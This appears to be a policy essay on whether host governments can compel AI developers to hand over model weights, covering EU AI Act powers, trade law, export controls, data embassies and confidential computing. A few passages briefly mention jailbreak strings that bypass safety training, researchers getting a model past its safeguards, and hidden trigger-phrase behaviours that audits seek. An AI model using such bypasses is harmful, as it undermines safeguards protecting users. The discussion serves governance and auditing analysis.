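Microsoft set up its Government Security Program in 2003, when some governments were considering Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. Agencies that sign an agreement can view the code of Windows and other products through a secure website, or in centres that Microsoft runs in cities including Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. Russia and China both joined in the first year. In the centres, officials can search and analyse the code but can't take it away. Microsoft chose these terms itself and gave up little that a competitor could use. However, reading the code does not prove to a government that the software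 on its computers was built from it.

In late 2014, China's bank regulator approved rules that would have required companies selling technology to Chinese banks to hand over source code, submit to audits and build in access for officials, according to press reports the following January. The US government and foreign business groups objected, and China suspended the rules in April 2015. Even so, the press reported that October that IBM was letting Chinese officials examine some of its software code in a secure room, from which they could not remove anything. Apple refused a Chinese request for source code between 2014 and 2016, according to teiss' *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul*.

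Russia made source code reviews a regular part of approving security software. According to press reports in 2017, Cisco, IBM and SAP had let Russian laboratories inspect their code, usually in "clean rooms" where reviewers could not copy or change it. Symantec stopped taking part in 2016 because it thought one laboratory was too close to the state. Hewlett Packard Enterprise allowed a review of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect intrusions, at its own centre outside Russia. No code left the building, but the reviewers could remember any flaws they found. American security experts worried that Russia would use such flaws in attacks, although nobody produced a case in which it had.

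The latest dispute is in India, where Reuters reported in January 2026 that the government had proposed 83 security standards for smartphones, including access to source code (Dawn's *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt*, 2026). Manufacturers would carry out a security assessment, which Indian laboratories could then check against the code. The industry association MAIT replied that this was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy. The government called the report fake, denied having proposed any measure to force manufacturers to share source code, and said it had framed no final regulations (The Wire's *Union Govt Refutes Report*). Both accounts could be accurate if officials had discussed a draft with companies without formally proposing it.

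India's recent record doesn't show which way this will go. Financial Express' *Govt seeks source code* (2026) reports that the government withdrew an order to put a state safety app on phones in December 2025, but insisted on rigorous testing of security cameras despite lobbying. Apple has only about 5% of the Indian phone market, so it could afford to lose those sales. But it makes a growing share of its iPhones in India, and those factories give the government more leverage than the sales do.

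A clean room would probably protect weights from copying at least as well as it protects source code. A programmer can learn a lot by reading code, but nobody can learn much from reading a trillion numbers or memorise them, so inspectors would have to run tools on the model instead. They could still memorise a short piece of text that bypasses the model's safety training, which is easier to find with access to the weights.

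### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act covers any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, even if it keeps every copy of the weights outside the EU. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), officials start with documents. They can request a developer's technical documentation and any further information they need to check compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). If that proves insufficient, or if they are investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, they can evaluate the model itself. To do so, they can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools,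 including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*).

That sentence does not mention weights. On a narrow reading, it excludes them, because legislators who named source code would also have named weights if they had wanted to include them. On a broad reading, source code is only an example, and officials are entitled to whatever access to "the model" their evaluation requires. The broad reading seems stronger, since a model can't do anything without its weights.

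The European Commission has adopted the broad reading. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) expressly lists access to model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer could still ask the EU's courts to strike out the reference to weights, because implementing rules cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does.

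Two industry associations had tried to narrow the draft in April. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted to remove weights from it (BSA, 2026). CCIA Europe wanted officials to use an ordinary interface first (CCIA Europe, 2026). The associations got few of the changes they asked for.

| Subject | What the associations wanted | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | BSA: no access for outsiders | Officials may request access |
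| The model's state during a test | BSA: inspect only | Inspect and modify |
| Timing | CCIA Europe: access to the model only as a last resort | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims |
| Logs of what officials do | Both: keep them | The Commission can have them switched off where necessary to protect the evaluation |
| Outside experts | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Developers can submit reasoned concerns |
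| Time to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |

The final rules grant "access to" weights and don't specify whether officials can take a copy, but the Act's confidentiality rules make a copy hard to justify. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it when they no longer need it. If officials can run the same tests on the developer's machines, a copy is not strictly necessary. They would have a better argument for one if the developer's restrictions interfered with the tests, but the implementing rules forbid such interference.

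Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe the Act's general approach as sending more sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The audience could still grow, because Article 78 leaves intact any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. The Commission's own archives are legally inviolable, but an outside expert's laboratory in Paris or Berlin may not be. The EU can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A Chinese developer might worry about its information reaching Washington this way, even if the EU used it only for safety.

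A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. So far the AI Office has relied mostly on talks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reported in August that the talks would continue and that the office might use its formal powers if they failed. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case of the office demanding weights.

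The rules work poorly for models that run on rented machines. BSA pointed out that a developer may have no right to give officials access to a cloud company's infrastructure, and the final text does not solve this. For example, a developer that cannot access its own model on AWS's Bedrock service would have to offer the AI Office a copy that it runs elsewhere.

### Source code and on-site inspections

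National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, paragraph 13, they can see a system's source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only if tests and documents have proved insufficient. The paragraph doesn't mention weights, so weights might get less protection than source code. An authority could try to demand them as technical data under the EU's general law on product inspections, which doesn't set these two conditions.

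Authorities have little reason to try this yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. It also gave the AI Office new powers over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy data "in any form" and get help from the police if the company obstructs them. A company that resists can also face daily penalties. Where national law requires a judge to approve the inspection, the judge checks that it is not arbitrary or excessive.

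A weights file in a developer's own data centre in Dublin would probably count as data that officials can copy if their task requires it. A rented data centre is harder to reach because the power covers the premises of the "operator", a term the AI Act uses differently from the cloud industry. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* lists the AI system's provider, deployer, importer and similar businesses, but not a company that only runs the building.

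The AI Office can also order a company to retain data. For inference logs, this could have the same effect as the New York court's preservation order against OpenAI.

### The French investigation of X

France's dispute with Elon Musk's social media platform, X, is an example of a company refusing access but staying in the market. In July 2025 investigators asked for X's recommendation algorithm, which decides what posts each user sees, and for real-time data on posts. They suspected someone had manipulated the algorithm for foreign interference. Poddar (2025), in *Elon Musk's X resists French request for algorithm data in criminal investigation*, reports that X refused, citing its legal rights and accusing two of the investigators' experts of bias. X also said it didn't know exactly what the allegations were, according to heise online's *Manipulation*.

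In November 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to include Holocaust denial by Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI, and in January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *France*). In February they searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and the former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino (JURIST, *France prosecutors search platform X offices for alleged cybercrimes*, 2026). Musk did not appear on the set date in April. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In late August Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*,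 2026).

Neither side seems to have said publicly whether investigators obtained the algorithm, and a Paris office may never have held a copy. The refusal led to a search and exposed X's managers to criminal proceedings, but X had not lost access to the French market by August 2026. Because this is a criminal case, the investigators do not rely on the AI Act and are not bound by its limits.

It is also unclear what handing over "the algorithm" would involve. In March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, published much of its recommendation code but withheld the model weights and training data. Someone looking for manipulation would need both the code, which describes the steps for ranking posts, and the weights, which determine how much each feature of a post counts.

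### Trade agreements and the definition of source code

Some trade agreements forbid governments from making disclosure of source code a condition of sale. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, a member may not require a company from another member to transfer its source code, or give access to it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban, which also covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code", rules out a blanket licensing condition. A regulator or court can still order a company to provide the code or the algorithm for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

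Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Britain, is narrower. It protects only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. Companies may still agree in commercial contracts to disclose code, and governments may require changes to code so that it complies with the law. The article has an exception for courts in patent disputes but none for regulators, who would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. The United States is not a member, so an American developer cannot count on Article 14.17 to protect software it owns.

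The United States had promoted these clauses for years. In October 2023, during World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on digital trade, it withdrew support for proposals on source code and cross-border data. The US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. The negotiators' July 2024 text has no clause on source code.

Whether the existing clauses protect weights depends on what weights are. A bank's program might score loan applicants by multiplying their income by one number and their debts by another, then adding the results. The source code contains the instructions to multiply and add, while the program loads the two numbers, which are the weights, from a separate file. A regulator with only the code couldn't tell how much debts affect the score. Large language models work in the same way, with far more weights and more steps.

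On this view, weights are not source code, because no programmer wrote them. They aren't an algorithm either, because the USMCA defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps, and weights are the numbers the steps are applied to. The Commission's implementing rules also list weights and source code separately. A developer could reply that the clauses exist to stop governments from extracting a program's valuable secrets, and that training now does much of what programmers used to do by hand. That is a reasonable argument about purpose, but it fits the wording poorly, and the USMCA protects an algorithm only if it is expressed in source code. A host could therefore probably demand weights as a condition of sale without breaching either article.

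Newer agreements do not appear to name model weights. Malaysia's October 2025 trade agreement with the United States comes closest, because it also forbids Malaysia to demand "other proprietary knowledge" from American companies as a condition of doing business. Unpublished weights fit that phrase well. But Malaysia signed under the threat of tariffs, and it is uncertain how long the agreement will last.

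### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

Regulators have good reasons to look beyond a model's ordinary answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request but comply after a little extra training, which a thief would give it. A hidden behaviour may appear only in response to a phrase that testers don't know. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's internals to find such problems reliably. A government whose hospitals depend on a model also has reason to check the developer's test results for itself.

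BSA argues that officials can achieve all this through a controlled interface, joint testing or secure hardware, while the developer keeps the weights. Inspectors could not retrain the model or examine its internals through an ordinary customer interface, but they could if they tested it on the developer's machines. BSA also warns that an EU demand for weights would set a precedent for countries with weaker security or legal protections. Those countries can make such demands without the EU's example, but a developer that has complied with an EU demand will find it harder to refuse them.

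In an inspection on these terms, the developer could load the model onto isolated machines and compute a hash of the weights, a short number that would almost certainly change if even one weight were different. The inspectors would compare it with the hash of the model that customers use, which addresses the old problem with Microsoft's viewing centres. They would then run their own tests, including extra training, and leave with the results. The machines would limit how much data can go out, and the developer would delete the retrained versions afterwards. For the comparison to be reliable, the inspectors would also need a way to check what customers' servers are running.

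Logging is the hardest detail to settle, because a developer that can see the inspectors' questions can train the model to pass the next test, but without any record it cannot tell whether someone copied the weights. BSA suggests a logging procedure that both sides agree on in advance. One version would let the developer record who connected and how much data left, while the inspectors encrypt the record of their questions and keep the key. The EU rules could accommodate this, because officials may have logs switched off only to the extent necessary.

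If the weights stayed with the developer, regulators would also not have to protect a copy from other countries' intelligence services. Christoph describes the AI Office's team for the most advanced models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer, so the office would struggle to find people to guard a copy as well as test it.

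## When the host's order conflicts with the developer's home law

Testing a model on the developer's own machines also avoids a conflict between the host's demands and the developer's home law. If a host government demands a copy of the weights, the developer's home government may forbid the developer to provide one. The developer then risks penalties against its local staff and property if it refuses, and against its headquarters if it complies. A cloud company that holds the weights can face the same conflict, with the added problem that the weights belong to someone else.

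### How courts treat a company caught between two laws

Some countries create this conflict on purpose with blocking statutes, which forbid people to give information to foreign authorities so that companies have a legal reason to refuse. France's 1968 statute makes it a crime to send business or technical documents abroad as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless the request comes through official channels. The penalty is up to six months in prison. Bank secrecy laws and export controls can have the same effect, although legislators wrote them for other reasons.

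Judges who face such a conflict rely on comity, the respect that courts in one country give to another country's laws without being strictly bound by them. The leading cases are American. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company sued to recover shares that the US government had seized during the Second World War. The trial court ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss authorities forbade this. The company produced some 190,000 documents that it could lawfully release, but the court dismissed its case because it had not produced the rest.

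The Supreme Court reinstated the case, because the company had tried in good faith and the risk of prosecution in Switzerland was a weighty excuse. But the excuse was only partial. The Court held that the company controlled the records despite the Swiss ban, and it left the trial judge free to assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case. It also indicated that a company would get less sympathy if it had invited the foreign ban to hide behind it.

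*Aérospatiale* (1987) arose from the crash in Iowa of an aircraft made by two companies owned by the French state. The companies refused to produce documents from France, citing the blocking statute. The Supreme Court held that a foreign ban does not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. Judges should instead weigh how important and specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether it is available elsewhere, and each country's interests. American judges have usually given the French statute little weight, partly because France has hardly ever enforced it. The best-known conviction, in 2007, ended in a fine of €10,000.

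Acting in good faith may not protect a company that withholds information because its home law forbids disclosure. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion, although Chinese law forbade them to respond directly to US authorities. The same year, the English Court of Appeal upheld an order that Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, disclose customer documents in breach of Iranian law. The court said judges should consider the actual risk of prosecution. Courts nearly always find that they have the power to order disclosure, so foreign law mostly affects whether they use that power and how severely they punish a refusal.

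If a host country's court applied the *Aérospatiale* factors, a developer would have a stronger case for withholding weights than logs. It could argue that it created the weights elsewhere, that officials can test the model without a copy, and that its home government treats the weights as a matter of national security. It would struggle to make these arguments about logs of conversations with the host's own residents. But the host's courts may follow different rules, and a secret national security order may never come before a judge. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act takes account of the conflict in one situation. When officials serve an interception warrant on a company abroad, the law of the company's own country counts in deciding what help is reasonably practicable.

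A developer could also obey the host and, if prosecuted at home, plead foreign government compulsion, the defence that another state forced it to act. In 1970 an American court accepted this defence from oil companies that had refused to supply a refiner because Venezuela had forbidden the sales. The defence comes mainly from competition law and requires a real order backed by a real penalty. Since a 2018 case about Chinese vitamin C exporters, American judges need not accept a foreign government's account of what its law required. I doubt the defence would excuse an illegal export of weights, because the export rules contain no such exception and the government can impose civil fines without proving intent. A wilful violation can mean 20 years in prison. Foreign pressure would probably reduce the penalty but not remove it.

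### Whether American law forbids handing over weights

All of this assumes that the home government has forbidden the disclosure. The United States issued a rule to that effect in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Officials would have presumed against granting a licence for most destinations, although 18 close allies got easier terms. The rule excluded weights that a developer had published, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains, and it attached security conditions to places abroad where companies stored advanced models.

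Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the Department of Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed for a repeal, so the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. It was still there in July 2026, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Many lawyers, including Kurosaki (2026) in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, have mistakenly described the rule as gone.

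The department has resumed using part of the rule. As Covington explains, when the department relaxed other controls on the UAE that month, it relied on the rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips to keep control of shipments there. It could presumably start enforcing the part about weights with a similar announcement.

For now, a developer that cited this rule to a host's court would be relying on a ban that its own government says it won't enforce. A judge might treat the rule much as American judges treat the French blocking statute. The export regulations apply to transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments out of the United States, so if the department did enforce the rule, a developer with a licence to run its model in Abu Dhabi could need another before giving the weights to a ministry there. The regulations also cover handing over a decryption key if the company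 knows that this will release controlled technology.

Other American laws fill a small part of the gap. The United States enforces rules against exports for military intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia, but these rules do not cover most countries that host American models. An American cloud company that gave a developer's weights to a foreign government without permission might commit economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. But a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company acting under a local court order had stolen anything.

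| American law | What it could stop a company from giving the host | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 rule | Weights of the most advanced closed models | In the regulations as of July, but not enforced |
| Letter to a named company | Whatever the letter covers | The only public one about models ended on 30 June |
| Military intelligence rules | Weights, for certain uses and countries | Enforced |
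| Stored Communications Act | Contents of users' conversations | In force, with exceptions for executive agreements |

### The order of 12 June 2026

The Department of Commerce can forbid a transfer within hours by writing to the company, without relying on the 2025 rule. According to HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had 90 minutes to comply.

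According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department notify a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use in certain countries. The second ground fits poorly because the regulation concerns countries such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreign person.

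The more serious objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees the model's answers but not its weights. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

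A letter about weights would have a stronger legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control law because they are the technology itself. But the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter to Anthropic did not identify any such item. I think a court would probably still side with the government on weights, because judges usually give it wide latitude on national security.

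A developer under pressure from a host could therefore ask the US government for a letter forbidding disclosure. This would create a legal conflict, but the host's court might reason as the Supreme Court did in *Rogers* and count the request against the developer. Because the US government can always lift the prohibition by granting a licence, export controls in effect turn a host's demand on a company into a negotiation between two governments.

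The June order ended in such a negotiation, but between the government and the company. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and promises the government earlier access to future models for testing.

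Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The company, which has employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The Center for Data Innovation complains that the settlement left no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. The cause of the order is also disputed. According to CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people claim that the real trigger was Anthropic sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecom company without White House permission. If so, the order was partly about which foreigners an American developer may share its models with.

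### The unpublished federal framework

The US government has since set up a standing process for reviewing new models but has not published the terms. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic, invited developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was voluntary and created no licensing requirement. The administration completed the framework in August. According to the Center for American Progress, it covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The Center calls the result de facto licensing because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic.

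Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that the framework does not restrict open models once developers have released them. It is not known whether it stops developers from sharing closed models with other governments, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed this as unresolved in October.

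Suppose a developer has promised Washington not to show new models to foreign governments first, and the EU's AI Office then demands access to a model before its release. A voluntary promise is not a legal prohibition, so it would carry little weight under the comity cases, however much the developer feared the consequences of breaking it. The developer might not be free to explain its refusal.

### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

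Washington can also influence host governments through the chips they import. In November 2025 the Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Just Security reports that the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that export licences also limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE. The public descriptions are too general to show whether the conditions covered a host government's own demands for weights.

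Most of this ended for the UAE on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) now allows exporters to send advanced chips without a licence to Emirati government agencies, to G42 and its affiliate Core42, and to eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Every end user must be on the approved list. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so its companies still need licences, and the department can still attach conditions to them.

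Just Security argues that weights in the UAE may become harder to protect from theft, because the US government has given up visibility and legal authority there. For the same reason, they may also become harder to protect from legal compulsion. A licence with security conditions gives the American side something specific to invoke if the host misuses a site. Without such a licence, it is left with the blunter threat of taking a company off the list, which would also hurt the American developers that use the company's buildings.

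The rule's one deadline is 6 April 2027, when G42 and Core42 lose their automatic approval unless they have become American companies. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Majority American ownership would let the US government give orders to the owner of the Stargate UAE buildings, but the buildings and most of the staff would stay under Emirati law. G42 would then face the same conflict as its American tenants, and Abu Dhabi would have to accept that its national AI company answered to a foreign government.

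### Why host governments object

Host governments see the June order as proof that the home government is the one to worry about. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, France's president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The paper compares this to satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because Washington could deny it the GPS signal. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some governments had begun to doubt whether they could depend on American AI. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked for trusted partners to have a say in such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

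Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally, since it may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern. He is probably right about the motive, because Americans lost the models too. But a hospital that loses a service is in the same position whatever the government's motive. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* says the episode strengthened existing ambitions for AI sovereignty.

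A host could respond with a blocking law that forbids companies to withdraw a service on a foreign government's orders. The EU has had a law of this type since 1996. It forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, though they can ask for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage them. The EU could in principle add export controls on models to the list of foreign measures the law covers. The developer's European subsidiary would then have a duty to keep the model running, but it could do so only if it had a working copy that headquarters could not switch off.

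### European rules against foreign orders

The EU and the United States have been preparing talks that should cover frontier models. An EU official told Axios that the bloc's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Two parts of that legislation deal directly with foreign orders.

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court judgment or official decision demanding personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The company may still have another lawful basis under the GDPR for the transfer, but those bases are narrow. The article clearly applies to inference logs, which are full of personal data. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

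Weights mostly fall under Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and covers non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU. Cloud companies must take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data where this would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement covers the request, the company may comply only if:

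- the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate;
- a court there can review the company's objections;
- that court can take into account interests that EU law protects, which would include trade secrets.

An ordinary American search warrant might pass this test, but a broad intelligence order would be less likely to. Even when an order passes, the company must hand over as little as it can and normally has to tell the customer first.

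Article 32 is unusual because it uses the host country's law to protect the weights. If a French developer rented servers in Frankfurt from an American cloud company, European law would require the cloud company to resist an American demand for the model. The article binds only cloud providers, so it does not help a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers. An American court could also still order the parent company to comply, though under *Aérospatiale* it would first weigh the European rule. The article's requirement for technical measures may prove more useful, because a parent company that cannot retrieve the data faces less legal risk on either side.

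### Data embassies

Governments can also try to settle the conflict by agreeing in advance whose law applies. A data embassy is a facility or data store that the host state agrees to treat as governed by another state's law. Estonia opened the first after signing a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records, such as its land and population registers, in a Luxembourg data centre, so that the state could keep working if an invader or a cyberattack destroyed the originals. Luxembourg's officials may not search or seize the servers, or enter the premises without Estonia's consent.

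Bahrain instead passed a law in 2018, to attract data centres, that gives a foreign cloud customer's own country jurisdiction over the customer's data. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, combines the two approaches. A foreign state could have a "private hub" for its own use or let an approved company run an "extended hub", in both cases under an agreement with Riyadh. In a "virtual hub", the law of a designated foreign state would govern the content of customers of an ordinary data centre. Interest has since spread to business, and in May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a paper on what they call digital embassies.

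| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who could enforce it against the host |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg | Treaty between the two states | Estonia, through diplomacy or international proceedings |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | Bahrain's own legislation | Bahraini courts, for as long as the law stands |
| Saudi private or extended hub (draft) | Agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state | The foreign state |
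| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | Saudi legislation | Saudi authorities and courts |

No developer appears in the right-hand column. A developer could not enforce a treaty itself and would depend on its home government to sign and defend one. In addition, Estonia's arrangement protects a state's own records, whereas a commercial AI site may hold an American developer's weights and a French ministry's conversations on the same machines. Applying the customer's law to everything there would put the weights under French law, so an agreement would have to treat the weights and the conversations separately.

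Such promises have no enforcement mechanism in a crisis. Embassies are the best test, since the rule against entering them without permission is among the oldest and most widely accepted in international law. In November 1979 militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages, with the Iranian government's approval. Iran ignored an order from the International Court of Justice to release them. The United States secured their release in January 1981 by agreeing to unfreeze billions of dollars in Iranian assets. It could put similar pressure on a host country by withholding chips, but that would not restore the secrecy of weights that officials had already copied.

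Data embassies are more useful against routine orders, which are also more likely. The law would bar a police officer with an ordinary warrant from searching the building, and an engineer who refused an order would have a legal reason that a local judge might accept. A host that wanted the weights anyway would have to break a public agreement, which would damage its standing with every other customer. A treaty protects better than a domestic law like Bahrain's, which the state can repeal without anyone else's consent. None of these arrangements eases the host's fear of being cut off, since they give the home government more control over the data.

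### The Nimbus contract

Israel reportedly bargained for a warning if foreign authorities obtained its data. In 2021 it signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract, known as Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon. In October 2025 *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that the contract contained a secret signalling clause. If a foreign court or agency obtained Israeli data from either company and forbade it to tell Israel, the company had 24 hours from the disclosure to pay the Israeli government a sum based on the foreign country's telephone code. The sum was 1,000 shekels for an American order (code 1) and 3,900 shekels for an Italian one (code 39). If identifying the country would reveal too much, the company was to pay 100,000 shekels.

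Google said the idea that it would evade its legal duties as an American company was categorically wrong, and Amazon said it had no processes for getting around confidentiality obligations in binding orders. Israel's finance ministry denied that it made companies break the law. None of the three directly denied that the clause exists, but *The Guardian* did not show that either company had ever made such a payment.

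If the report is accurate, Israel expected American law to prevail over its contract and tried to make sure it would find out when that happened. The clause may be of little use in practice, because a coded payment reveals what a secrecy order forbids the company to reveal, and an American judge would be unlikely to accept the code as an excuse. A developer would find it even harder to get this kind of warning about a host government's orders, because the local staff who sent the signal could go to prison.

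## Running a model while its weights stay encrypted

A customer who receives a coded payment learns only that someone has already taken its data. Technical protection is meant to keep the host government from obtaining readable data, whatever its laws permit.

Disk encryption protects the weights only until the model starts, because the server then holds a readable copy in memory. To avoid exposing that copy, a developer could use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, or decrypt the weights only inside hardware that prevents the machine's owner from reading them. Homomorphic encryption is safer in theory but far too slow for large models.

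### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers it cannot read. In a toy version, the secret key is 101, and encrypting a number means adding a random multiple of 101 to it. So 3 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and 4 might become 4 + 5 × 101 = 509. A computer without the key can multiply 710 by 509 to get 361,390. Someone with the key divides that by 101 and finds a remainder of 12, which is 3 × 4.

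An attacker could easily work out the key in this toy version, so real schemes add a small random error to every encrypted number. The errors grow with each multiplication, and the computer has to run a slow clean-up step before they grow large enough to corrupt the answer. The encrypted numbers are also much larger than the originals.

In 2024 a research system called THOR took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT, a 2018 language model with only 110 million parameters, or weights. It ran on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. In 2026 a system called Cachemir cut the time for Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, to just under 100 seconds per token. Without encryption, a data-centre GPU can produce roughly 100 tokens a second from that model for a single user, so the encrypted version is about 10,000 times slower.

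A model with two trillion parameters is 250 times as large as one with 8 billion. If the time per parameter stayed the same, it would need about seven hours for each token, and even a thousandfold speedup would leave 25 seconds per token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would normally save time, but the choice of weights depends on text that the server can't read.

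Both systems also leave the weights readable and encrypt only the user's text, which suits a hospital that doesn't trust an AI company. A developer that doesn't trust the data center running its model needs to encrypt the weights as well. This would be slower still, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

### How a protected chip gets the key

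Confidential computing is practical today because the chips do ordinary arithmetic on decrypted weights. The protection comes from controlling which machines receive the decryption key and who can look inside them afterwards. On Nvidia's hardware, the process runs as follows:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a private signing key into each GPU. No software on the machine can read this key.
2. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed. The server's main processor, from Intel or AMD, starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off area whose memory it encrypts, and records a hash of the software it loads there.
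3. The two chips sign reports of what hardware and software are running. These signed reports are the attestation.
4. A server outside the host country compares the reports with a list of approved versions. Nvidia offers a service that does the comparison, and the developer can keep the final decision on a server of its own.
5. If everything matches, the developer's server sends the decryption key to the confidential virtual machine.
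6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted link to the GPU, which refuses outside requests to read its memory.

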